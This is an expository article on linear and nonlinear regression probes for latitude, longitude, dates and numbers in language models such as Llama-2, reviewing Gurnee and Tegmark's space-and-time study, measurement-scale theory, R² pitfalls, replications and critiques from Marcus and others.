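# Probes for Place, Date and Number in Language Models, and Whether They Preserve Magnitude

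## What a probe for a place, a date or a number measures

A regression probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that researchers fit to a language model's internal state to predict a quantity: the latitude of a city, the year a person died, the value of a number. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of text. It is not given a map or a timeline, yet a linear formula applied to its internal state can often place Los Angeles roughly where it belongs. Researchers disagree about what this shows. The model might hold something like a map, with Los Angeles at the right point. Or the formula might rely on the name's association with words like "California" and place it where such names usually go. Much of the disagreement is about magnitude, meaning whether a probe's outputs preserve the order and distances of the true quantity.

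Regression probes grew out of probing classifiers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. A regression probe predicts a number instead of a class, which raises new questions about scale.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 entries in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer changes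 the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ like this:

$$h_i' = h_i + \text{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i' + \text{MLP}(h_i')$$

Both parts add to the vector without replacing what is already there, which is why people call it a "residual stream", as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. Each token position has its own stream (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that because the contributions add up, the output of any component can influence any later one, not just those in the next layer. Here, an activation is the vector in the stream at one position after one layer. It is a sum of many contributions, so a city's location, if the model encodes it at all, shares the vector with the spelling of the name, the grammar of the phrase and whatever helps to predict the next word.

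The choice of position matters because few names fit into one token. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that Pythia, another open family of models, splits 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures, with a median of three tokens per name. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model can use the whole name. Before the first layer runs, the vector there represents only the name's final fragment.

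### Fitting and scoring the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted the best-known probes for place and time, and later studies have reused their data and their steps. They ran 39,585 place names and the names of 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a separate probe at each layer. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per name, and the true values into $Y$, which has one column for years of death or two for latitude and longitude. Ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

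$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $(A^\top A + \lambda I)W = A^\top Y$, and so

$$\hat W = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y, \qquad \hat Y = A\hat W$$

A probe for a single quantity is one direction in activation space. Its output for a name is the dot product of the activation with that direction, plus a constant if the probe has an intercept, as Barenholtz's do. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predicted every training item from a fit to all the others, then kept the value with the smallest error.

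The penalty and the held-out test both address a problem caused by the large number of dimensions in activations. When there are more dimensions than items, a linear formula can usually fit any set of targets exactly, even random ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe to 26 numbers in models with 4,096 dimensions and got a perfect fit at every layer, so the fit could not be used to choose a layer. Probing studies therefore score the formula on items that were not used to fit it. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) repeated the place-name procedure on models of many sizes, using the prompt "Where is X in the world?", and held out 20% of the names, as in the original split.

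Testing a probe on a random split can reveal that it has memorised training items, but not that it relies on regularities the training and test items share. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their essays. Average agreement with the assigned grades (quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.587 on randomly held-out essays but 0.379 on essays from a collection absent from training. They concluded that the probes had picked up traits of particular collections, such as topic and task. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) states that probe performance "reflects both the representation and the observer fitted" to the property.

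Two scores recur in this literature. The first is R², the share of the variance of the true values $y_i$ that the predictions $\hat y_i$ account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out items. The other is the Spearman correlation, which replaces both lists of values with their ranks and correlates the ranks. Stretching or squeezing the outputs doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same.

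### Which comparisons a scale allows

"Preserving magnitude" can mean several things, and the standard terms for them come from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. On a nominal scale the numbers are labels, like those on football shirts, and any one-to-one replacement is allowed. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, records order, which any increasing function preserves. An interval scale also records differences and allows only changes of the form $x' = ax + b$, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero and allows only $x' = ax$.

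Stevens used calendars as an example of an interval scale. The gap from 1700 to 1800 is twice the gap from 1800 to 1850, but it makes no sense to say that 1800 is twice as late as 900, because the point from which a calendar counts is a convention. One life can be twice as long as another, because durations, like counts, have a true zero.

| Quantity | Scale | Meaningful comparison | Comparison to avoid |
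|---|---|---|---|
| Country | nominal | same country or not | any order among code numbers |
| Year of death | interval | earlier or later; sizes of gaps | "twice as late" |
| Latitude | interval | further north; sizes of gaps | "twice as northern" across the equator |
| Longitude | interval, within a stretch that does not cross 180° | further east; sizes of gaps | differences taken across the 180° line |
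| Lifespan, population, value of a count | ratio | all of these, and "twice as many" | none |

Longitude's zero at Greenwich is a convention, like the start of the calendar, but longitude also wraps around. Two islands at 179° east and 179° west are two degrees apart, but their coordinates, 179 and −179, differ by 358, so a linear probe has to place them at opposite ends of its range. A degree of longitude also covers about 111 km at the equator but only half that at 60° north, so equal steps in longitude are not equal distances on the ground.

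A probe preserves order if a larger true value always gets a larger output. It preserves intervals if equal differences in the true quantity $y$ give equal differences in the output, which means that the output has the form $ay + b$ with $a$ above zero. Whether a probe preserves intervals depends on the target scale, which the researcher chooses. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained its probes on the base-2 logarithm of each number. A probe that preserves intervals on that scale preserves ratios on the ordinary one, so its outputs for 10 and 20 are as far apart as its outputs for 100 and 200.

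Stevens meant his scale types to restrict the choice of statistics as well as to classify measurements. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes his view as being that one should use only statistics that are invariant between equally legitimate versions of a scale. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the typology as a guide for data analysis and say that its users have never dealt with the classical criticisms. The place of rank correlation is also unsettled. In 1946 Stevens argued that it assumes equal steps between ranks and so requires an interval scale, but the 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists it under ordinal. These disputes matter little here, because we can ask which relations a probe's outputs preserve without ruling out any statistics.

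### Four deaths and three probes

Three imaginary probes predict the death years of four people, who died in 1710, 1740, 1820 and 1890. The first predicts the typical year of each person's century. The second gets the order of the deaths right but the number of years between them wrong. The third is exactly a hundred years late for every person.

| True year | Century probe | Ordered probe | Late probe |
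|---|---|---|---|
| 1710 | 1750 | 1760 | 1810 |
| 1740 | 1750 | 1770 | 1840 |
| 1820 | 1850 | 1780 | 1920 |
| 1890 | 1850 | 1880 | 1990 |
| **R²** | 0.79 | 0.74 | −1.02 |
| **Spearman** | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of the true years is 1790, and the squared distances from it add up to 19,800. The century probe's squared errors are 1,600, 100, 900 and 1,600, which total 4,200, so its R² is 1 − 4,200/19,800, or about 0.79. The ordered probe's squared errors total 5,100, which gives an R² of about 0.74. The century probe therefore scores higher, even though it cannot distinguish between people of the same century. The ordered probe is also flawed, because it returns gaps of 10, 10 and 100 years where the true gaps are 30, 80 and 70. The late probe preserves every interval exactly but has by far the worst R² of the three.

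R² alone therefore cannot show whether a probe preserves magnitude. Spearman correlation over the whole set is of limited help, because the century probe still reaches 0.89 by putting the two centuries in the right order.

The same thing happens with real data, to a greater degree. Barenholtz built a predictor for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures that uses only each item's true country or century and returns that group's mean in the training set. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 1.00, after rounding, for year of death. The deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so differences within a century make up less than half a percent of the variance. A probe could get every one of those differences backwards and its R² would hardly change. Detecting such errors requires a test within the groups, for instance subtracting each century's mean from both the probe's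 outputs and the true years before correlating them.

### The probe's output and the model's own geometry

So far the question has been about the probe's outputs. People often confuse it with the question of whether the activations themselves lie in order and at the right distances before anyone fits a probe to them. The answers can differ because fitting a probe uses thousands of true values, and the regression pulls the probe's outputs towards them.

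Gurnee and Tegmark describe how their own probes could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model had one direction for each country, all at right angles to one another, and no other information about location. A probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results, and its outputs would run correctly from south to north. In the activations, though, every country would be equally far from every other, with Norway no closer to Sweden than to Chile. After testing probes on countries left out of training, they took the results as weak evidence that the model does have spatial features but that the probes were "memorizing the transformation from model coordinates to human coordinates".

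A linear probe can score well even when most of the variation in a network's features is not linear in the quantity being predicted. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points in a square through a neural network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about a hundred output features, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the features from the coordinates. This reverse R² levelled off near 0.2, so about four fifths of the variation in the features was not linear in position. When a network with 1,024 features was trained under a strong penalty on large weights, the probe's own score, the forward R², was again 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99. Forward R² therefore did not distinguish a flat copy of the square from a warped surface that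 contains it.

The real models in that preprint are vision models, so its results may not carry over directly to place names. A language model's activation for "Oslo" must also hold much besides latitude, so a low reverse score for latitude alone would be expected. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a quantity faithfully encoded along a curve scores low. But the logical point carries over, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) makes it for language models: the geometry that a set of linear probes gives to a range of values does not describe where the activations for those values lie.

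Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, probed for the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. In three small open models, the best probes reached a held-out R² between 0.54 and 0.69. They call this decodability "strong", which overstates 0.54, but the activations clearly contain something a probe can use. It does not look like a number line, because when they averaged the activations for each order of magnitude, the averages showed no clear progression from small to large.

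Researchers can also study the geometry with little or no fitting. Cacioli measured the distances between pairs of activations directly and tested whether they follow the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, built a time axis by subtracting the vectors of some early texts from those of late ones, and ranked other texts along it. This method still uses labelled examples, though far fewer than a regression. They scored it mainly by agreement between rankings, which tests order much more than distance.

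### Five views of what the probes find

Researchers have offered five accounts of what a probe for a place, a date or a number measures. The accounts partly overlap, and in the same model one could hold for cities and another for numbers.

- Models hold linear coordinates for space and time, so that a probe needs only to find the directions along which latitude, longitude or date increases.
- The probes exploit names and word associations, which are enough to sort items by country or century and say little about position within them.
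- Models keep magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equally far apart.
- Models store a number as separate digits or as a set of repeating, wave-like codes, and the probe assembles a magnitude out of these.
- Models lay values out in order along a curve, and distances hold when one measures along the curve, even where the straight line between two points is misleading.

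## The view that models hold linear coordinates for space and time

Much of what people write about a place depends on where it is: the weather, the neighbouring towns, the language on the street signs. A language model could store each of these facts separately, or it could store the place's position and get some of them from that. People who hold the coordinate view think that training pushes models towards positions, because positions are a more compact way to hold the same information. As a formula, the view is that the activation for a place name $x$ has the form

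$$h(x) = \text{lat}(x)\,u + \text{lon}(x)\,v + r(x)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are directions that are the same for every place, and $r(x)$ is the rest of the activation. A linear probe recovers latitude if some direction picks up $u$ but not $v$, and $r(x)$ hardly varies along that direction. Dates would have their own direction.

Gurnee and Tegmark made the fullest case for this view in a 2023 paper, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They asked whether models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world, and reported evidence for the latter. They took the question as literally as possible and tried to extract an actual map.

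### Six sets of names

They built three datasets for space and three for time, each covering a different range. Several come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Names | Contents | Source | Quantity predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | cities, natural places, structures | DBpedia | latitude, longitude |
| United States | 29,997 | cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, landmarks | DBpedia, census data | latitude, longitude |
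| New York City | 19,838 | schools, churches, transport, public housing | the city's open data | latitude, longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | a dataset of notable people | year of death |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 | DBpedia | release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | a collection of past headlines | publication date |

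Gurnee and Tegmark tried to leave out obscure items, because a probe can't find what the model never learned. They included a place in the world dataset only if its Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, using each person's Wikidata number as a rough measure of fame. They also put all works by one creator in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not date one Queen song after training on another.

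About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark reordered these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be trained on activations at the word "Iowa". But the model can still attend to "Iowa" from the last token, so the probe could locate these places approximately even if the model encoded only the location of the state or province.

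The choice of the last token follows earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that the early and middle feed-forward layers supply information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. If models handle location like other facts, it should appear there too.

### Scores by dataset and model size

They fitted probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six smaller Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion). The table gives the R² on held-out names for the Llama-2 models, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. For each model, the first figure is for the linear probe and the second is for a nonlinear one.

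| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

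The linear scores rise with model size on every dataset. The rise is small for world places, where the smallest model already scores 0.88, and much larger for headlines and New York City. Pythia scores well below Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

High R² values can occur alongside large errors in kilometres or years. When Barenholtz refitted the probes on the 7B model, the median error was about 760 km on a subset of the world places and 95 years for year of death. The place predictions are accurate enough to put most cities in roughly the right region, but too imprecise to make a usable map.

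Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores for New York City because most of the names there are obscure, and they took the jump to 0.36 at 70B as a sign that large enough models "could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities". This is their least secure interpretation, because a predictor can get about that score from the spelling of the names alone, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

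In all six datasets, the scores climb smoothly over the first half of the layers and then level off. One would expect this if the model starts from fragments of a name, identifies the place or person over several layers, and retrieves related facts along the way. The climb fits the coordinate view, but it would look much the same if the model retrieved only the country.

### Why the small gain from nonlinear probes counts as evidence

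Before this work, most evidence that models represent features along straight directions came from features with two or a few values, such as whether a statement is true. Latitude and time are continuous, and a network could store them in some bent or folded form that no single direction captures. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a second kind of probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units:

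$$\hat y = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets the probe fit nonlinear relationships. For the 7B model, $W_1$ alone has about a million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe of one quantity. If a linear probe missed much of the information about latitude, the nonlinear probe should recover some of it and score clearly higher.

The nonlinear probe beats the linear one in nine of the table's eighteen comparisons, and never by more than 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or "at the very least" in a form that a linear formula can decode. The qualification matters because the test shows only that a nonlinear probe finds little that a linear one misses. The activations themselves may not lie along a straight line, as with the warped surfaces that Kutluozen and colleagues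 describe. For headlines in the 7B model, the nonlinear probe also does much worse than the linear one, 0.467 against 0.564. A nonlinear probe can fit a nearly linear relationship, so a gap this large probably means that it overfitted, which makes it a poor test of whether nonlinear information is there.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, ran a more searching test on two of the datasets, US places and works of art and entertainment, in Llama-2-7B. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release year $z$. Modell let the target vary too, and looked for the smooth function $f(z)$ that a linear formula could predict best:

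$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \text{penalties on } w \text{ and on the bending of } f$$

Fixing the mean and variance of $f$ rules out the trivial solution, a constant. If the model represented time on a stretched or compressed scale, the best $f$ should be stretched or compressed too. At every layer, the best $f$ was very close to the year itself. This is stronger evidence for the coordinate view than the comparison with nonlinear probes, at least for release dates between 1950 and 2020.

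The result for places was less favourable, because a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations could predict another function of location better than either latitude or longitude. In both datasets, Modell also found many further functions that a linear probe could predict, and they too became more predictable over the first half of the layers. Latitude, longitude and date are therefore only some of the many functions that these activations encode linearly.

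### Prompts that ask for the fact, and prompts that distract

In the main experiment, the model's input was only the name, after the marker that opens every text. Gurnee and Tegmark then added different prompts before the name. If a model computes a place's location only when the context requires it, a prompt requesting the latitude and longitude should raise the probe's score. Such prompts, and hints that a place was in the United States or in New York, made little or no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation is that the model can't determine at the last token of a name which facts will be needed next, so it is useful to make the main ones available whatever the question.

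Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores more than expected. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them somewhat, as expected, since capitals change how a name splits into tokens. On headlines, adding a full stop and probing there raised the score, which suggests that the model gathers some of a sentence's meaning at its closing punctuation.

The paper sums up these results as "fairly robust to prompting", which is fair for prompts a person might write. The effect of random tokens is harder to reconcile with the view that each place has fixed coordinates. These tokens contain no information about where Lisbon is, yet they change the activation enough to move the probe's output.

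### Transfer between kinds of places and works

A latitude probe fitted to both cities and lakes could do well even if the model had one latitude direction for cities and a separate one for lakes, because regression can add the two. The view requires a single direction for both. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out all items of one type, fitting the probe to the rest and predicting the coordinates of the omitted items.

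This test used proximity error, which is the share of the dataset's predicted points that lie closer to a place's true location than the place's own prediction does. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a random one averages 0.5. The measure adjusts for how close together places are, because missing by 500 km is a serious error on the US East Coast but a minor one in Siberia.

| Dataset (Llama-2-70B) | Type included in training | Type left out |
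|---|---|---|
| World | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For places and people the probes lose little accuracy, so the separate-directions explanation looks wrong. Art and entertainment is the clear exception. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works roughly in order, but it got the dates wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to a shift in the whole set of predictions, caused by the uneven spread of songs, films and books over the decades. Such a probe would be like the late probe in the example of the four deaths, which has the right order but the wrong zero point.

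They left out only the smaller types, never the one that makes up most of a dataset, so no probe was trained on lakes and buildings and then tested on cities. Country membership would also transfer between types, since a probe that has learned where to put Switzerland can place both Lake Geneva and Bern.

### Space neurons and time neurons

Researchers fit these probes to known locations and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for parts of the model that do a similar job without being fitted to those labels. A neuron in a feed-forward layer takes the dot product of the activation with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. Its input weights therefore define a direction in activation space, as a probe does, but the model learned them through next-word prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose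 input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that individually track location or date quite well across all the types of item in a dataset.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" treats a fitted probe's performance as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents a coordinate. It treats a single neuron's performance as a lower bound, since models usually spread a feature over many neurons.

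One of these neurons, number 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model a sentence stating that a given work by a given creator "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. They held the neuron at the same value for every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely continuations. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

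This experiment is the most direct evidence in the paper that the model uses something like a date when it answers. But it covers only three works and one neuron, and while it shows that the decade in the answer can change, it doesn't measure whether the decade changes by the right amount.

They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-token loss rose most. With one space neuron off, nearly all of the ten worst passages were about climate, and many stopped where the article gives a climate classification. With another off, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. Both results are consistent with neurons that encode location. The evidence that neuron 3610 encodes time is weaker. Only two of its ten worst passages stop partway through a year, and most of the others stop just before a song or album title. Knowing the period helps to predict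 a title, so 3610 could still be a time neuron, but it could equally be a popular music neuron whose activity happens to vary with date.

### What they claim, and the mesh they conjecture

Gurnee and Tegmark are not quite consistent about whether the model uses the directions that the probes find. They write in the introduction that the neuron experiments provide "strong evidence that the model is truly using these features". They are more careful in the discussion, where they say they have "barely scratched the surface" of how models use spatial and temporal information internally.

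Gurnee and Tegmark claim that Llama-2 has basic ingredients of a world model. They distinguish a set of coordinates from a dynamic causal world model, which could predict how a situation would unfold or what would follow from a change. They conjecture that coordinates underlie such a model, but say they have not shown it.

They also doubt that latitude and longitude are the form in which the model keeps positions. Their guess is a "discretized hierarchical mesh". The model would have a set of reference points at each of several scales, perhaps continents, then countries, then cities, each with its own direction $b_{\ell k}$ (point $k$ at scale $\ell$). It would represent a place as a weighted mix of the nearest ones:

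$$h(x) \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k} a_{\ell k}(x)\, b_{\ell k} + r(x)$$

Suppose that at the finest scale a French town has weight 0.7 on Paris (latitude 48.9) and 0.3 on Lyon (45.8). A linear probe that maps the Paris direction to 48.9 and the Lyon direction to 45.8 will output 0.7 × 48.9 + 0.3 × 45.8, or about 48.0, a sensible latitude for a town between the two. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to add more reference points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods, and to locate names among them more accurately.

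The mesh is a weaker claim than the formula at the start of this section, because it has no latitude direction independent of the reference points. If each place had all its weight on a single point, the mesh would encode only group membership, with one direction per country. So the conjecture depends on whether a town halfway between two reference points gets a mixed activation. Modell found something that looks like one level of such a mesh. After a rotation chosen to make the learned functions easier to interpret, many of them peaked over a single US state, and the ones for time separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. But a model that represented only states and decades could also produce that pattern.

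### Geographic probes from tiny models to large ones

Some readers found the map unsurprising. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder pointed out in his newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that much older and smaller systems already encoded geography, and he asked for comparisons with them on established tasks. Gurnee and Tegmark had argued that earlier studies used only a few hundred well-known cities and got fairly weak correlations.

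In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot ran the world dataset through six families of models that generate text, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, and several families of encoders, such as BERT, which process a whole passage at once. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and R² rose steadily with size within model families, with no threshold at which geography appeared. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as large.

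Larger models have longer activation vectors, which could raise a probe's scores by giving it more inputs. To test this, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length, and found slightly worse scores. This is a weak check because the doubled probe computes $AW_1 + AW_2 = A(W_1 + W_2)$, which the original probe could already compute. The penalty is smallest when $W_1$ and $W_2$ are equal, when it is half the original. The doubled probe is therefore the original probe with a weaker penalty, and it couldn't have benefited from the extra length. A better check is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions. When Barenholtz reduced them to 300, Llama-2-7B still reached 0.86 for latitude and Pythia-2.8B 0.74, close to their full scores of 0.88 and 0.76, so the difference between these two models does not come from the length of their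 vectors.

As model size increased, the probes' average error fell on every continent, but the errors became more unequal across both countries and continents, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The probes did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors tended to be smaller in countries whose names are frequent in a sample of the training text, though the correlation was mild, and the population of the place itself made no difference. If models do hold a map, it is probably more accurate for regions that people have written more about.

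### Repeats on newer models

The original results replicate on Llama-2 itself. Barenholtz got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death with the 7B model, each within 0.01 of the published score. *How High Is 0.6?* reports 0.218 for New York City, compared with the original 0.219.

Evidence from newer models is limited. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted latitude and longitude probes to 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the models belong to Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Held-out R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and fell to about zero when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. They say this replicates Gurnee and Tegmark's result across all five families.

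That is generous, because Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities. Each probe learned from 36 and predicted nine. With so few cities, scores below the original 0.9 are unsurprising. The original scores rose with model size, but these did not. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.53 and 0.43. Perhaps even small models encode the locations of 45 major cities, or perhaps the test is too noisy to show a trend. Shuffling the coordinates shows that the probes were not merely fitting noise, but it can't distinguish a map from a set of country labels. Wu and colleagues did not test dates. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on all six datasets using models from 2025, or any version of it using a model released in 2026.

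Feuerstein and colleagues provide related evidence from commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and whose internal layers are not accessible. For a set of famous places, an axis built from two pairs of examples gave scores that correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Because the method involves so little fitting, it is much less likely to have produced the geographic pattern itself.

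Feuerstein and colleagues' results for time fit the coordinate view less well. They averaged the vectors of each day's news articles from May 2020 to October 2025 and built time axes from sets of earlier and later days. An axis ordered the days between its examples well but did not reliably order days before or after them, and axes built from nearby days worked better than a single axis for the whole period. They conclude that the axis reflects changes in news topics and gives a local order more than an absolute date. If the vectors contained one straight direction for time, an axis built from 2021 news should still work in 2024. The method may be partly responsible, though, because an axis built from one year's news also picks up that year's topics.

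## The view that the probes read names and word associations

Some researchers think that probes for place and time get their scores from associations between words. On this view, a probe would put Malmö near Copenhagen because the two names occur with the same words, whether or not the model encodes a position for either. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) uses these two cities to explain how a system that learns only from text could pick up geographic information. The cities are in different countries, but people often mention them together because a bridge connects them. Texts link places for many other reasons, such as a municipality that two towns share or a storm that hit them both.

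The idea is easiest to write down for static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. Let $v_x$ be the vector for a place name and $v_w$ the vector for some other word. A linear probe multiplies $v_x$ by a weight vector. With a large vocabulary, any weight vector is some combination of word vectors, $\sum_w c_w v_w$, so the probe's output is

$$\hat y(x) = b + \sum_w c_w\,(v_w \cdot v_x)$$

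Each dot product measures how similar the name is to one word. The predicted latitude is therefore a weighted sum of these similarities, and none of the words has to be about latitude.

### Geography from word counts

This idea is older than large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each passage, so that words from similar passages get similar vectors. According to Barenholtz's summary, these vectors recover the relative locations of cities. Gupta and colleagues (2015) and Konkol and colleagues (2017) used regression to predict figures such as the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities from Word2Vec vectors. Word2Vec is a 2013 method that learns static embeddings by predicting words from their neighbours.

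Liétard and colleagues compared static vectors with language models. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X", and fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the models' vectors for the name. They fitted the same probes to Word2Vec vectors. The table gives the average error on held-out cities.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
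|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km |
| BERT-large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 km | 3,876 km |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km |

Word2Vec beat every language model with the nonlinear probe, but BERT-large's error was about 370 km smaller than Word2Vec's with the linear probe. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models were not significantly better than Word2Vec overall, and that the predictions were fairly accurate about the continent but not precise.

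Liétard and colleagues used thousands of cities, so Gurnee and Tegmark's complaint that earlier studies covered only a few hundred doesn't apply to them. Gurnee and Tegmark objected to this study because its models were small. The largest had 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than Llama-2-70B.

Some evidence supports the point about size. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) compared Liétard and colleagues' errors with those of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, when prompted for coordinates. The 13-billion-parameter model was off by 864 km on average, but it answered for only 89% of the cities, and the rest may have been harder. With three worked examples in the prompt, it answered for 99%, and the average error was 1,069 km, still far below Word2Vec's 2,612 km. Larger models can clearly produce better coordinates than a probe gets from word vectors.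 But Gurnee and Tegmark never fitted a probe to word vectors on their own data, so readers couldn't tell how much an R² of 0.9 improved on what word vectors would give.

### Marcus's objection

The first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper claimed that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The later version claims only the "basic ingredients" of a world model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about language models, answered the first version in his newsletter in 2023. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that a correlation between activations and locations is not a model of the world. He wrote that Dallas and Austin both turn up in sentences about Texas, and that discovering this doesn't require a large language model. He also doubted that large models did any better at this than older techniques.

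Marcus pointed out that the published map puts many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which no sensible person would do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom he quotes, added that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never meet. Both complaints apply more to the probe than to the model. The probe is trained to minimize squared error, so if an activation doesn't settle whether a name belongs in Ohio or in England, the longitude with the lowest expected error is somewhere in the ocean. Gurnee and Tegmark also chose longitude as a target, which forces a linear probe to treat it as a line.

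Davis's other argument is harder to answer. If the model works out distances from the positions the probe finds, and the probe puts a city in the ocean, the model should give a predictably wrong distance between that city and one the probe places correctly. Davis would have bet at very long odds that the model doesn't make this error. A probe's R² can't show whether Davis is right, because it would be the same whether or not the model used those positions. Researchers can, however, check Marcus's doubt about older techniques with the same names and the same regression.

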